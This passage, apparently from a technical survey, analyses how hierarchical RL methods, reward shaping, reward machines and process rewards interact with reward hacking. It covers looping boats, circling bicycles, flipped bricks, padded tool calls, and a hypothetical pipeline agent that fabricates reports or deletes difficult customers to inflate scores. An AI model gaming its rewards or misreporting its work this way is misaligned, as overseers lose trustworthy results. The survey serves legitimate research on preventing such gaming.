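In the boat race, letting the agent switch options before they finish brings back the hack. Suppose the agent has learned the values of "race" and "return" assuming that each runs to its end. When the boat reaches the power-up, continuing to the finish is worth $10 \times 0.99^7$, or about 9.3. Returning to the dock and racing again is worth about 9.9, because the boat would pass the power-up a second time. The agent switches to "return". One square later, racing is worth 10.2 and continuing to the dock only 10.0, so it switches back. The boat now moves between the first and second squares forever, although neither option was designed to do this. A designer who uses options to restrict the agent's behavior therefore has to make the agent finish them.

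### Abstract machines

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1998) deliberately restrict which policies an agent can follow. The designer writes a program, called a *hierarchical abstract machine*, that the agent must run. The program sometimes fixes the next action and sometimes calls a smaller machine as a subroutine. At *choice points* it leaves the decision open, and the agent learns only what to do there. Their simplest example is a machine that repeatedly chooses right or down, which excludes every policy that goes up or left. An agent running it could not loop between two squares, because it could never choose to go back.

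Parr and Russell wanted to make learning faster, and they compare their machines to the plan libraries of HTN planners. They tested a navigation machine on a grid with about 3,600 states. The machine let the agent choose a direction at each intersection and a strategy for getting around each obstacle. With it, the agent needed 270,000 learning steps to reach a level of performance that ordinary learning reached after 9 million.

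They also prove that learning converges to the highest-reward policy among those the machine permits. A designer would want this guarantee if the machine excludes every hack. But if it permits a hack that earns more reward than honest work, the agent is guaranteed to learn to hack eventually, and may do so sooner because the search is smaller. A gap in the restriction is therefore more dangerous here than in an HTN, where the planner may return an honest plan because it found that one first.

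### MAXQ and its two standards

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, has the agent learn how to do each subtask as well as which one to choose. For every subtask, the designer specifies when it ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward* that rates the states in which it can end. The main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with two subtasks, getting a passenger and delivering them. Both use a third subtask, "navigate", which may move the taxi but may not pick up or put down the passenger. A similar limit in the pipeline would close one of the gaps in HTN plans, because the agent can't fabricate a report while cleaning if the cleaning subtask has no action that writes one.

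MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while the agent carries out the smaller task $a$ from state $s$. $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward for completing the rest of subtask $i$ afterwards. In one taxi example, the agent loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for a delivery. Getting the passenger takes two actions and delivering them takes eight, so at the top level, getting the passenger is worth $-2 + 12 = 10$. But the "get" subtask only counts rewards until the passenger is in the taxi, so the 12 points that come later don't affect how the agent learns to get the passenger.

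This leads to two standards for a good policy. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, losing 1 point per move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. A hierarchically optimal robot always leaves by the upper door, while a recursively optimal robot with the same pseudo-reward for both doors leaves by the nearer one, even when this makes the whole journey longer.

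Under hierarchical optimality, the policy for one subtask can serve rewards outside it. This is useful in the maze, but in the pipeline it gives the agent a reason to delete hard-to-predict customers during cleaning, if a better evaluation score later brings more reward. Recursive optimality removes that reason because the later score doesn't count towards the cleaning subtask. Myopic training, which shortens the optimisation horizon, relies on a similar idea. But ignoring later rewards also removes the agent's reason to do useful things, such as keeping a column that the model will need.

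Removing the agent's reason to delete customers doesn't guarantee that it will stop. If the agent loses 1 point per command, and deleting a broken record takes one command while repairing it takes three, deletion is the best policy for the cleaning subtask on its own. The top-level task still counts the reward for the whole job, so hacks that depend on which subtasks the agent chooses remain possible.

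Designers may also bring the outside incentive back to improve performance. Dietterich notes that if the pseudo-rewards for the two doors are $-2$ and $-6$, matching the distances left to travel, the recursively optimal policy becomes hierarchically optimal as well. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) also mentions giving selected subtasks the relevant facts about the wider situation as parameters. Either change helps the robot choose the right door. In the pipeline, a pseudo-reward that rated cleaned tables by their resulting evaluation scores would again favour the table without the difficult customers.

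An agent can also game the condition that ends a subtask. Dietterich considers a case where the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room succeeds when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the best policy for that subtask is to leave. The robot then enters the first room, whose subtask is to get out again, and goes back and forth forever, with each subtask counted as a success every time. Dietterich fixes this by counting only the goal as success in the second room, but warns that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

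### When a proxy can't be gamed

Options, machines and MAXQ all shrink the set of policies the agent can follow. Skalse and colleagues studied how the choice of policy set affects reward hacking in general. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true objective, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. This is obviously the case if the rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies the same way, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

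Their first theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction. One example is the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random). On any such set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The paper's abstract states only that one of the two rewards must be constant, which omits the equivalent case. So if the true objective is non-trivial, a proxy that can never be gamed either ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or is trivial. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

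The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Unless two rewards agree about every small change in these visits, some change raises one return and lowers the other.

#### Finite sets of policies

The second theorem is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies and any true reward have a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The original statement required only two policies with different visit counts, and two points always lie on a line. With just two policies, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them correctly or reverses them.

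Skalse and colleagues give an example of a good proxy on a finite set of choices. A cleaning robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable on the eight possible choices because it never scores a truly worse choice above a better one. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

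The first proxy fails when the robot can act randomly. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing otherwise has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.5 each. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

#### What this gives a designer who uses options

An agent with only a few options can still have infinitely many policies, because it may choose among the options at random, as learning agents usually do while they explore. The second theorem then doesn't apply. Whether a useful unhackable proxy exists depends on the particular set of policies, and Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set that allows one and another that doesn't.

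If the agent always chooses deterministically, the theorem applies, but it would apply without options too, because the set of all deterministic policies is already finite in the finite environments the paper considers. The theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the designer's. The proof constructs that proxy by altering the true reward, so it doesn't help a designer who can't write the true reward down.

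Under the definition, hacking requires a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Removing policies can eliminate such pairs but can't create them, so a safe proxy stays safe and an unsafe one may become safe. The boat with "race" and "return" is an extreme case: if it starts from the dock and must finish each option, it can only race, which leaves a single policy and nothing to rank. With slightly more choice, a designer could run every policy and inspect the results, but the number grows quickly, since five options and ten decision points already allow nearly 10 million deterministic policies.

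*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. Switching between these two can't raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but the guarantee doesn't cover other policies that the agent might learn along the way.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. A pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never find them, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. They still conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. Options can limit the available policies, provided that someone chooses them with the hacks in mind.

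### Options that the agent learns

Writing options by hand is laborious, so researchers have looked for ways to learn them. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that learns the options' internal policies, their stopping conditions and the choice among options together. The designer specifies only the number of options. In the four-room grid, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. When the goal moved, the agent recovered faster than agents without options.

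Natural-looking subtasks of this kind do not restrict which policies the agent can learn, because option-critic lets every option start in any state and use any primitive action. It also trains every part of every option to increase the return on the whole task, so if the reward is faulty, the options become good at exploiting the fault. In the boat race, this training would favor an option like "fetch".

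The learned structure is often not much of a decomposition either. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists the known ways in which it collapses: options shrink to primitive actions, one option takes over the entire task, or several become nearly identical. The first follows from how option-critic learns when to stop. It adjusts the stopping probability according to

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o'),$$

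the difference between the value of the current option and that of the best one. This is never positive, and a negative value makes stopping more likely. Training can therefore raise the stopping probability but never lower it.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether the learned stopping rule contributes anything. They compared ordinary option-critic with a version in which every option had to stop after one primitive action. The figures are the expected number of steps to the goal in the four-room grid, with a limit of 1,000.

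| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Having more options helped by almost the same amount when each option lasted only one step. Liu and Jing attribute the benefit to redundancy. The policy inside a single option often got stuck on a bad action, and adding options reduced the chance that all of them were stuck in the same state from 59% to 4%. On a version of the task that gives a reward only at the goal, adding some random exploration inside a single option cut its average from 306.7 steps to 55.4, about as good as eight options without the added exploration. These are small navigation tasks, and the results with neural networks were too noisy to show whether learned stopping helped or hurt.

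None of these experiments measured gaming, but the collapse matters for it because an agent whose options last one step can change course as freely as one with no options. An agent with a single dominant option is likewise an ordinary agent trained on the whole reward.

Bacon and colleagues contrast their method with older ones that train each option on a reward for its own subgoal, which they criticize for ignoring the effect on the overall return. But when the overall reward is faulty, ignoring it keeps the fault out of the options' training. This helps only if someone can write subgoal rewards that are harder to game than the overall reward.

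## Paying for subtasks: shaping, reward machines and process rewards

An agent that is rewarded only when it completes a long task may never learn the task, because it rarely finds the whole solution by trial and error. Designers therefore often add *subtask rewards*, which reward the agent for completing part of the task or making progress on it. These give the agent a reason to go through the stages, so they might also discourage it from faking the result. But each subtask reward is a new proxy, and in some of the best-known cases of specification gaming, agents collected the partial credit and ignored the task.

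### A boat, a bicycle and a brick

The racing boat that Skalse and colleagues cite comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game whose goal, most people would say, is to finish the race quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for moving round the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

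Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempt, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since part of every circle heads towards the goal.

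In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent received one subtask reward for grasping the brick, which the software judged by the brick's height. At one stage of the design, the software measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the agent got the reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues, who made this case famous, describe the point as the bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. They present the case as a badly specified final outcome, but Popov and colleagues trace it to the grasping reward.

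The arm also failed in other ways. Sometimes it grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Sometimes it held on to the brick, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues list a reward of 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 for having it stacked. With those values the best policy is still to stack, so this last failure differs from the boat's. An agent can get stuck on a subtask even when finishing would bring more total reward, if it has to give up some reward on the way.

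Popov and colleagues needed the subtask rewards because agents rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing. With an extra reward for grasping, the agents slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made this faster, but they still didn't learn to stack. They solved the task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. A policy trained this way succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

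### The loop in numbers

Consider a simplified boat race of at most 1,000 steps, with no discounting. Crossing the finish pays 100 points and ends the race. Three targets pay 10 points each and reappear, so that a circling boat can hit one every 10 steps. A boat that hits each target once and then finishes earns

$$3 \times 10 + 100 = 130,$$

while a boat that circles until time runs out earns

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10} \times 10 = 1{,}000.$$

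A bigger reward for finishing doesn't solve the problem. If finishing earns 2,000 points and the finish is 100 steps from the targets, the boat scores highest by circling for 900 steps and finishing just in time. This earns 2,900 points, compared with 2,030 for the intended run. Cutting the reward for each target to 1 point doesn't solve it either, because 900 steps of circling still add 90 points. The boat gains from delay whenever it can collect a positive reward repeatedly and waiting carries no penalty. With the original target rewards, a penalty of more than 1 point per step would make circling lose points, but to set that penalty the designer has to know how quickly the boat can hit targets.

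### Taking the payment back

A safer subtask reward charges the agent for losing progress as much as it pays for making it. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which should be higher in states closer to completion. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. This is *potential-based shaping*, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

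The reason is that the payments cancel. Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of $\gamma$, so they add up to zero. In a closed loop the agent ends where it began, so $s_T = s_0$ and the loop earns

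$$(\gamma^T - 1)\,\Phi(s_0).$$

Without discounting, this is exactly zero. With discounting and a positive potential, the loop costs the agent a little.

If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, the payments over a whole run add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen derives the same result for single actions. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, its value with shaping is

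$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtraction is the same for every action in $s$, so the best action stays best. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

To apply this to the boat, the designer removes the reward for hitting targets and places three marks along the course. The potential is 10 points for each mark behind the boat, so the boat gains 10 when it passes a mark and loses 10 when it goes back past it. At the finish, the boat receives 100 points and loses the 30 it has accumulated, for a total of 100. Circling in the lagoon earns nothing. The boat must also lose the accumulated points if time runs out, or it could stop beyond the third mark and keep 30.

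Ng and colleagues also show that this form is necessary unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a suboptimal policy the best one. They trace some well-known faults in shaped rewards to bonuses that lack this form. The bicycle's reward lacked it because it rewarded approaching the goal without penalizing moving away.

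The guarantee holds for any potential, even a bad one. If the arm's potential were the height of the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick would earn a reward that the arm would lose by the end of the run, so stacking would still be the best policy. A bad potential can slow learning, though, and an agent whose training stops early may still be flipping bricks. The most helpful potential is the best achievable return from each state, which the designer would know only after solving the task.

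### Paying each subtask once

A potential can depend on completed subtasks only if the state records them. Klassen describes a test in which Ng and colleagues had an agent collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They added the number of collected flags to the state and used the negative of a rough estimate of the remaining distance as the potential.

A *reward machine* keeps such a record separately from the environment and uses it to decide what to pay. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of symbols for events such as "the agent has picked up the coffee". In its simple form, a reward machine over these symbols has five parts:

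$$(U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r).$$

$U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the initial state and $F$ is a set of states that end the task. Given the current machine state and the events that have just occurred, $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. A *labelling function* detects these events by mapping each environment step to the set of symbols that are true after it.

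A machine for the boat race could have these transitions:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Boat hits target 1 | $u_1$ | 10 |
| $u_1$ | Boat hits target 2 | $u_2$ | 10 |
| $u_2$ | Boat hits target 3 | $u_3$ | 10 |
| $u_3$ | Boat crosses the finish | End | 100 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. An agent that does the task as intended still earns 130 points, but one that circles earns 30 on the first lap and nothing after that. The agent has to see the machine's state as well as its own position, or it couldn't tell which targets still give a reward.

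The drawback of the strict order is that a boat gets no reward for finishing if it takes a faster route that misses the second target, much as an HTN planner rejects a good plan that its written methods don't cover. The designer could add a transition that gives a reward of 100 for finishing from any state, but then the boat could skip targets.

A reward machine doesn't by itself stop an agent from looping for reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current step, so the original CoastRunners score could be written as one. The boat's machine prevents such loops because none of its transitions leads back to an earlier state. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) lists repeated reward for an already completed subgoal among the difficulties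 of writing subtask rewards by hand. Its tool, SPECTRL, takes a specification such as "reach $q$, then reach $p$, while avoiding the obstacle and keeping some fuel" and generates a similar machine that never returns to an earlier stage. It also adds partial credit in a way that provably preserves the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic. The resulting policies completed each benchmark task at least 97% of the time.

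Like other checkers with a fixed number of internal states, reward machines can't verify that an agent ran as many evaluations as training runs if the number of runs is unlimited. They also base rewards on the labelling function's output, so if a detector labels a flipped brick as grasped, the agent can again earn the reward without grasping it.

### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also used the stages of a task without rewarding them, by starting some practice runs partway through, for example with the brick already in the gripper. In the most thorough version, each run began at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The agents were rewarded only for a finished stack. They had learned nothing from that reward when every run began with both bricks on the table, but now every agent learned to stack within a million steps, equivalent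 to less than an hour on 16 robots.

This method doesn't change the reward, so it can't create a loop like the boat's. But it requires a person or program that can already get through most of the task. For a language-model agent, the designer would also need to restore files and running programs to their state partway through a job.

### A final reward that pays for the wrong thing

Potential-based shaping keeps subtask rewards from changing which behavior the final reward favors, so it also preserves any mistake in the final reward. In the customer pipeline without discounting, the honest run and the invented report both earn 1 before shaping and $1 - \Phi(s_0)$ after it, so the agent still has no reason to prefer honest work. With discounting, the invented report earns more than the honest run before shaping, and shaping doesn't change the difference.

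A reward machine can do better here because the agent keeps the machine's rewards. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 0.2 for each of the five steps, if they are completed in order. Writing a report at the start then earns nothing, and the honest run earns a total of 1. This has the same effect as an HTN method that lists the steps in order, except that the agent can still write the fake report without being rewarded for it.

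But an agent that deletes the difficult customers while cleaning the data goes through the same five events and also gets a reward of 1. If the company makes the last reward grow with the evaluation score, this agent gets more than an honest one. Neither method can correct this, because nothing in the reward distinguishes a good score from an inflated one.

### Scoring each step of a language model's work

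Reward machines need a detector for every subtask, but nobody can write one for each useful step of open-ended work such as video editing. Developers can instead use a *process reward model*, a learned model that scores an agent's intermediate steps. An *outcome reward*, by contrast, scores only the finished product.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026), Zhao, Cao and Hu compared the two kinds of reward on agents that edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and held back 81 tasks, from six films, for testing. The tasks followed four stages of a human editor's work: selecting shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and making a "fine cut" that adds sound and transitions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates with each.

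The training method runs the agent on a task several times and compares the results. With an outcome reward alone, every action in an above-average run becomes more likely, including the useless ones. Zhao and colleagues added a score for each turn, so that turn $t$ of run $i$ received the credit

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

$A_i^{\text{out}}$ measures how far the run's outcome was above or below the average for that task. $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ does the same for the turn's score, compared with the same turn in the other runs. A separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the turns. The weight $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 throughout training in one version. In another, it started at 0.5 and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which only the outcome counted.

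| Training | Overall score | Shot selection | Fine cut | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, falling weight | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more frames, reasoned longer and called more tools, all of which the scoring model rewarded, but it often used up its budget before delivering anything. It scored 0.482 on shot selection, which was below the untrained model and almost the same as the 0.478 it would have scored by choosing every available shot.

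This mechanism differed from the boat's loop, where the boat gained by accumulating rewards over a longer run. Here each turn received credit only for its own score. Looking at the footage once more may well be a sensible step, and the scoring model could rate it highly every time. The downside appeared only when the run hit its limit, and it affected the rewards for individual turns only through the shared outcome term.

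Letting the weight fall to zero removed most of the problem and gave the best overall score. Nearly all of the gain over the outcome reward came from the fine cut, the longest kind of task. Good and bad turns were most mixed there, which may explain why the outcome reward, which treats them alike, worked less well. But the fine cut is also the only kind of task whose outcome score comes entirely from an AI judge, so some of the gain could come from better matching what the judge scores highly. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, which a developer who can't measure outcomes reliably wouldn't see.

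### Milestones from successful runs

A *milestone reward* is given for particular events on the way to a goal, so it relies less on a judge's opinion of each step. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, February 2026) used one to train agents that operate phone apps. When an agent completes a task, a language model turns that run into a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". In later runs, software compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list and rewards the agent if the two are similar enough. The agent can't skip ahead, and each milestone counts once. This is in effect a reward machine whose states form a single sequence, except that a language model writes it and it advances based on text similarity.

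Successful runs get the extra reward only at steps that hit a milestone. In a failed run that reached $k$ of the $K$ milestones, every step gets partial credit of $k/K$, and steps that hit a milestone also get a bonus. The weight of these rewards falls during training, as in the video-editing study.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL completed on two phone benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues trained the models on AndroidWorld and used MobileMiniWob++ to test whether the skills carried over.

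| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Process | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Milestones | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Milestone rewards had the highest success rate in every column. Zheng and colleagues emphasize the results on the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, where success was 14.3% before training, 9.5% with outcome rewards and 19.0% with milestones. Those figures would match three, two and four successes out of 21, so they are weak evidence. The results are also all success rates, so they don't show how often agents gamed any of the rewards.

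Agents could game this design in two ways. An agent that reaches four of five milestones and then taps around aimlessly still gets 0.8, before weighting, for every aimless step, though the falling weight limits how much reward this earns. More seriously, the milestones come from runs that passed the outcome test, so if an agent passes by a trick, the language model can turn the trick into milestones. The model also revises the list when a run finds a shorter path, so a shortcut could replace legitimate milestones. ChatHTN's learned methods have the same weakness, since they store whatever passed the verifier.

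### Checking steps against a known solution

Process rewards look more promising when software can check each step exactly. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem from a graph showing which quantities depend on which others, then turned the graph into a story, for example about the number of animals in a zoo.

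Because the graph is known, software can extract the steps from a model's answer and compare them with the correct ones. It checks the value of each quantity and which other quantities the model used to calculate it. An answer counts as fully correct only if every step and the final number are right. Zhang and colleagues report that adding this kind of check to the outcome reward reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on complex problems.

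Here a model games the outcome reward by reaching the right number through invalid reasoning, and the check detects the invalid reasoning. Extra steps that only look careful earn no reward, unlike the extra inspections in the video-editing study. But the method needs a complete, correct solution for every training problem. The company in the pipeline example doesn't have one, because it doesn't know in advance what the cleaned table should contain or how accurate an honest model would be.

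### Adding up step scores or taking the worst one

How training combines step scores also matters. Suppose a process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. A good solution with three steps at 0.9 totals 2.7. A padded solution with ten mediocre steps at 0.6 totals 6, and a solution with four steps at 0.9 and one serious error at 0.1 totals 3.7. Training on the sum favours both worse solutions over the good one.

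PURE, a training method from 2025, replaces the sum with a minimum. The credit for step $t$ in a solution with $n$ steps is

$$\min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n),$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$. From the first step, the good solution is now worth 0.9, the padded one 0.6 and the one with the error 0.1. SPECTRL does something similar when it scores a finished run by its least satisfied subtask or constraint.

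When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, extra steps can never raise it, so padding doesn't help. Omitting steps can never lower it either, so an agent that takes one safe step and stops may get full marks, and an outcome reward has to give it a reason to finish. The minimum is also sensitive to scoring errors, since a mistakenly low score on one good step lowers the score of the whole solution. It isn't clear that the minimum would have helped in the video-editing study, where training didn't add up the turn scores.

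### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, another October 2026 study, give an exact condition for when a step reward is safe to maximise. Let $h$ be the history of a run so far. $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ is the set of next actions that can still lead to the best expected outcome, provided the agent continues as well as possible. $\mathcal{A}^*_S(h)$ is the corresponding set for the total of the step rewards. Every policy that maximises the step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if

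$$\mathcal{A}^*_S(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

The condition applies to the total reward an action leads to, so a step with a low score can still be the right choice if it makes better steps possible later. It fails if the step rewards give a worse action a total equal to or higher than the best action's.

Wu and colleagues tested this in a setting where an agent has to identify a hidden answer and can query tools for evidence. A correct answer pays less the more the agent has spent on queries. Suppose that a query multiplies the final payment by 0.9, and that the agent is 80% sure of its answer with one query left. Answering now is worth 0.8. If the query would raise its chance of being right to 85%, using it is worth

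$$0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765,$$

so the agent should answer. A step reward of 0.1 for gathering evidence raises the value of the query to 0.865 and reverses the order. A step reward below 0.035 would leave the order intact, although it isn't potential-based. This is the kind of further assumption that Ng and colleagues' result allows for: the designer can use other forms of reward if she knows how large the gaps between actions are.

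In this small setting, Wu and colleagues could calculate the best action at every point. They found that different rewards produced different policies, and that matching the step rewards more closely to the outcome reward shifted the agent's decisions accordingly. Nobody can calculate the best action for an agent that edits films or writes software. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero during training avoids the need to, because the outcome alone then determines which actions are best. However, habits from earlier training can persist. The video-editing agent whose step rewards were phased out still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes.

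Under the condition, the outcome reward determines which policy is best, which is a problem when that reward can be gamed. In the pipeline without discounting, the honest run and the invented report earn the same outcome reward, so a step reward can favour the honest run without violating the condition. If the company discounts later rewards or subtracts reward for each command, the invented report scores higher on outcome. To make honest work the best policy, the company then has to choose a subtask reward that violates the condition.

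## Deciding that a subtask is finished

A rule about the order of subtasks constrains an agent only if something reliably detects when each subtask is done. That completion check is itself a proxy, and an agent can game it like any other. In the customer pipeline, a rule might stop the agent from training a model until it has validated the table. If the check accepts an empty file as proof of validation, the agent can satisfy the rule by creating one.

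### What the labelling function does

A reward machine gets all its information about the world from its labelling function, which takes an action and the states before and after it and returns the events that occurred. In the pipeline, those events might be "cleaned", "validated", "trained", "evaluated" and "reported". A short program could detect "cleaned" by checking for duplicate rows, while detecting "evaluated" might require a language model to read the agent's log. A false positive lets the agent move on without finishing the subtask, and a false negative holds it up even though it has finished.

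Most research on reward machines assumes perfect labels. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents with perfect labels and then corrupted some of the labels at random. In one grid world, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find the cookie. Corrupting 30% of the labels cut the success rate from 100% to 61%. In another grid world, a sign in the first room tells the agent which object to collect. The same amount of noise lowered success only to 97%, but every failure came from collecting the wrong object. One wrong label while the agent is reading the sign puts the machine in the state for a different goal, and the agent then pursues that goal even if every later label is right. Random errors seldom occur at that moment, but an agent whose training rewards a particular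 error could learn to cause it every time.

### Digging in the same square

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Gold lies under the four rightmost squares of a grid. Delivering it gives a reward of 1, each move subtracts 0.05, and reaching the depot ends the run with or without gold. The robot can't see whether it has found any gold. It has only an estimated probability of gold for each square, and some of the estimates are wrong.

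Thresholding the estimates counts a dig as successful if the estimate for that square is at least 50%. This worked while the errors were small but failed whenever an error put a square on the wrong side of the threshold. Independent belief updating uses the estimates to keep a running probability that the robot has gold, and treats every dig as fresh evidence. Agents that used it usually exploited the errors by digging in the same square repeatedly.

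Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the arithmetic. Suppose the estimate for a square is 0.3. After one dig the robot's belief that it has gold is 0.3, after two it is 0.51, and after $k$ digs it is

$$1 - 0.7^k,$$

which passes 97% at ten digs. The real probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does.

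This is not specification gaming, because the reward depended on real gold and the extra digging earned nothing. The agent's behaviour corrupted only its own record of progress. But if a system rewards an agent based on such a record, or uses it to decide when the agent may start the next subtask, the same behaviour lets the agent collect the reward or move on without doing the work.

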